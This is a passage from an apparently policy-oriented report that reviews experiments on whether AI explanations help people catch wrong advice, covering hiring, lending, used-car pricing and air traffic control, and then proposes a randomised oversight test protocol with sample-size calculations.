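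Trust can be a misleading measure of whether an explanation helps its reader. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), higher trust and a stronger feeling of understanding partly accounted for people's increased over-reliance. People who did better on a test of which inputs mattered also made better decisions. A provider should therefore test understanding with questions that have right answers instead of asking people whether they understood.

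### Early experiments on clear models and explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, and the model used either two inputs or eight.

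In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than the others did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

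Information overload is the likely reason. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its errors better than people who saw the formula in the earlier experiments. The third result gives some support to asking recruiters to record their own opinion before they see a score, although the comparison is between experiments, not between randomly assigned groups.

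Bansal and colleagues noticed that in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it, so anything that made people agree with it more would have looked like a benefit. They therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test.

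On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced its answer reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant gain on the book reviews or logic questions either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. This didn't happen with book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

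Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

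Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, an airline might gain more from choosing experienced recruiters as overseers than from improving the tool's explanations.

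### Trials since 2025

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
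| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Reliance score | 55 | 56 |

Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues count this as support for their prediction, but the increase was only just significant in a one-sided test, and they found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. People mainly agreed with the AI more often, which raises accuracy when the AI is usually right. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 62% to 67%, lower than the AI's own, so every group would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

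The trial also tested a second kind of transparency, in which some people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details. People were more willing to accept the advice when the two verdicts agreed, although the experimenters had ensured that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement did not change people's decisions. A CV tool that shows separate scores for experience and qualifications could have the same effect.

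Two other experiments had similar results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on AI predictions, largely wrong ones, so accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive version also made people much slower. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right.

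A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. This time, the improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

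That finding is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in many ways from those without them. It also measures improvement over people working alone, which explanations can produce just by persuading people to follow an AI that is better at the task. The used-car trial is better evidence on oversight because it randomly assigned explanations and separated right advice from wrong, though its sample was much smaller.

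### Recruiters and bankers with a biased system

The experiment most relevant to the AI Act comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

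One group of 460 participants decided without AI advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Plus and minus signs based on LIME showed whether each characteristic counted for or against an applicant. A recruiter could see, for example, that being male had raised one applicant's grade and being female had lowered the other's. The instructions warned that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination.

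The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians. So neither the warning nor the plus and minus signs stopped the bias from influencing their choices.

The trial can't show whether the explanations themselves helped or harmed, because everyone who had AI advice also saw explanations. People ignored the advice so often that they earned no more than the group without AI, though most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Overseers can therefore reject too much good advice and still let discrimination through.

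In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, a tendency that a better explanation would not change. The Centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), therefore calls for safeguards beyond human checks.

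### When explanations do reduce over-reliance

The best counter-evidence is a maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022). In it, 340 people had to find which of four exits was the real one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the people also saw the AI's suggested route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that route passed through a wall.

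In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced this over-reliance, and accuracy rose. Another 170 people received the same routes in words, such as "left, up, right, up". They accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the drawn route, and about as often as people who had no explanation.

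Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. In a small maze, the drawn route saves little effort because the maze is easy to solve unaided. In a large one, following the line to see whether it hits a wall is far easier than searching for the exit. The written route saves little effort at any size because the reader has to trace it through the maze step by step.

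This account reconciles most of the findings. A highlighted word in a beer review shows why the AI classified the review as positive, but the reader must still read the rest to check that classification. The used-car explanations gave reasons for the AI's verdict, but checking them meant valuing the car. Such explanations give people reasons to agree with the AI without making its answers easier to check.

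Evidence from other tasks fits this too. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people open the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about data. With citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and wrong claims as less accurate than without any explanation. The experiments did not measure what people decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the underlying evidence, while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. It isn't clear which causes which.

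The effort of checking explains the Joint Research Centre's result less well, because a recruiter can see at a glance that gender has raised a grade. But participants earned nothing for noticing this, since their pay depended on the applicant's performance. Easy checking is therefore not enough, because people also need a reason to act on what they find.

The maze experiments are limited because the researchers wrote the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A real explanation, especially an unfaithful one, may look sound even when the model is wrong.

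For the aviation and hiring systems, this means putting a fact the reader can check next to the recommendation. "Northport crosswind 38, limit 33" works like the drawn route, because a pilot can compare it with another source in seconds. A highlight on "flight attendant recruitment software" also works, because a recruiter can see the mistake at once. A highlight on the dates around a career break is weaker because it shows what affected the score but not that the score is too low. The recruiter still needs the warning in the instructions.

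### Trials with air traffic controllers

SESAR, the EU's research programme on air traffic management, has funded several projects on explanations for controllers. One of them, MAHALO, ran its main trial with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the trial and analyses results from 32 of the controllers.

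Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts between aircraft by hand. Weeks later, they supervised an AI agent in 18 short simulations, in which it proposed a new heading for one of two converging aircraft. The proposal followed the controller's own style, the group's style, or neither. The screen showed the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or with both the diagram and a short text.

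The match between a proposal and the controller's own style affected whether controllers accepted it, how far they agreed with it and how well they resolved the conflict. When the AI ignored their style, controllers responded better if its proposal happened to leave roughly the distance between aircraft that they preferred. Westin and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which 16 controllers unknowingly received replays of their own past solutions and accepted them more often, and faster, than other advice.

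A manufacturer that counts acceptance as success could therefore end up with a tool that repeats each controller's habits, including the bad ones. MAHALO varied the style of the advice and the amount of explanation, but not whether the advice was right, so it did not test whether controllers catch errors. The controllers seem to have seen the need for checking. According to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the EU's summary of the project, they were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its output without inspecting it first.

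A second project, ARTIMATION, compared three displays of a proposed solution. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested them on 21 people, about half experts and half students close to finishing their training. The plain display showed only the solution. A heatmap added the safe and unsafe routes the software had explored, and a storyboard showed the solution step by step, with the latest moment to act.

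| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Plain | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Solution easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why" (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| "I understand why" (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The extra displays made the solution harder to follow and did not give people a better sense of why the software had chosen it, which the displays were meant to do. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary, but the evidence is thin. The averages are all multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from only nine people, and they record opinions of a new display after very little practice. The results still suggest that a manufacturer should not add a display to a controller's screen until tests have shown that the display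 helps.

### Testing the bank's letter

All of these experiments studied people who make decisions or advise on them. The bank's customer instead receives the decision and must work out what to do about it. Even research on counterfactual explanations can focus on the decision-maker. For example, *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) used simulated hiring decisions to study how these explanations affect a biased AI's influence on the person choosing.

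The apartment experiments come closest to the customer's problem, because they measured whether ordinary people could work out what a model would predict. People did this best when they saw a formula with two inputs, and worst when they saw one with eight inputs. This supports a letter that explains two main reasons and puts the other 28 inputs on a separate page. But understanding a refused loan is very different from predicting apartment prices, so the bank should test its own letter.

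It could give volunteers a fictional customer's file and one of three letters. The first only refuses the loan. The second adds the two reasons, a short job history and a high card balance. The third adds what the estimate would have been if either had been different. All three come with the list of data the model used. The bank then asks questions that have right answers:

- Would reducing the card balance to €4,000 have brought the estimate below the limit? (Yes.)
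- Would waiting until the customer had been in the job for a year have done so? (No.)
- Is anything on the list wrong, and what would you do about it?

For the last question, half of the files should contain a planted mistake, such as a payment recorded as missed that the customer's bank statement shows was made on time. A good letter leads more people to find the mistake and ask for a review. If more people also dispute files without a mistake, the letter has made them more suspicious but no better informed.

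Understanding a letter in a test is easier than acting on one after a refusal. Once the letter is in use, the bank could randomly send each customer one of two versions, then compare how many customers ask for a review and how many of those reviews change the decision. Both versions must meet the legal requirements, so the bank can use the bare refusal only in the test with volunteers.

### A test protocol

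Researchers argue in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* that the law should require tests of human oversight. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor advice even when they received an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, propose that harmonised standards should refer to the state of research on automation bias. Until a standard sets a test method, the provider of the CV tool could proceed as follows:

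1. **Choose the cases.** Select 32 CVs and have three experienced recruiters judge them without seeing the tool's scores. The tool should be right about 24 and wrong about eight. Most of the wrong ones should be errors that the instructions warn about, such as low scores for qualified people with career breaks, but at least two should be of a kind that the instructions do not mention.
2. **Include a control group.** Assign recruiters at random to two groups that see the same CVs, scores and instructions. Only one group sees the highlighted passages. A third group with highlights in random places would show whether highlighting persuades people whatever it marks.
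3. **Record behaviour first.** The main outcome is the reliance score. Record time and workload as well, and report right and wrong advice separately. Ask about trust and satisfaction at the end, and do not count the answers as evidence of benefit.
4. **Calculate the sample size.** Decide on the smallest improvement worth having, and recruit enough people to detect it.
5. **Fix the stopping rule.** Write down before the trial when it will end and which results would end it early.

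An error rate of one in four is higher than the tool's real rate of 11%, and it may make recruiters more suspicious than they would be at work. With a realistic rate, each person would see only three or four errors, so the trial would need many more people.

For two groups of equal size, the number of people in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of people's scores. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Suppose the provider wants to detect a 5-point rise in the reliance score, which would mean that people reject 10 percentage points more of the wrong advice while accepting the same share of the right advice.

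With 24 right and eight wrong recommendations, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 10 points. Recruiters also differ from one another, so 12 is a safer assumption. Such differences added very little in the used-car trial, where people's accuracy varied about as much as chance would produce. With a standard deviation of 12, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 5.76 = 90.3, so each group needs 91 people. Rounding up to 92 gives 184 recruiters in total and allows a check exactly halfway. Detecting a rise of 2.5 points would take four times as many recruiters.

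The provider should analyse the results once all 184 participants have finished, with a single earlier check after 92. It should stop at that check only if the p-value for a benefit is below 0.001, or if the group with highlights accepts wrong advice at least 10 percentage points more often than the control group. It should not add participants just because a result is nearly significant. A team that checks five times during a trial and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of announcing a benefit that doesn't exist.

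The provider also has to decide in advance how it will respond to each result. If the reliance score rises and recruiters have time to read the highlights, the provider can keep them and put the results in the technical documentation. If accuracy rises only because recruiters accept more of the system's recommendations, right or wrong, the highlights have not improved oversight, and the provider should redesign or remove them. If the trial finds no clear difference, the provider should report the range of effects consistent with the data, since the highlights may still have a small benefit or a small harm.

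Aviation applicants will rarely find 184 pilots or controllers. If each controller handles 32 cases with the explanation and 32 different cases without it, in random order, about 91 controllers are enough in total. With 32 controllers, as in MAHALO's analysis, such a trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more.

| Reader | Planted error | Control | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
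| Recruiter | A qualified applicant with a career break scores too low | Score and instructions, without highlights | Reliance score |
| Controller | The proposed heading leads towards a third aircraft | Proposed heading alone | Bad headings caught before the controller sends them, and time taken |
| Pilot | The recommended airport's runway closed after the last data update | Name of the airport alone | Wrong diversions rejected, time taken, and other tasks missed |
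| Maintenance engineer | The tool mistakes a scratch for a crack | The tool's verdict alone | Reliance score, and time per part |
| Bank's customer | The data include a missed payment that never happened | Refusal and list of data, without reasons | Mistakes found and reviews requested, compared with needless requests |
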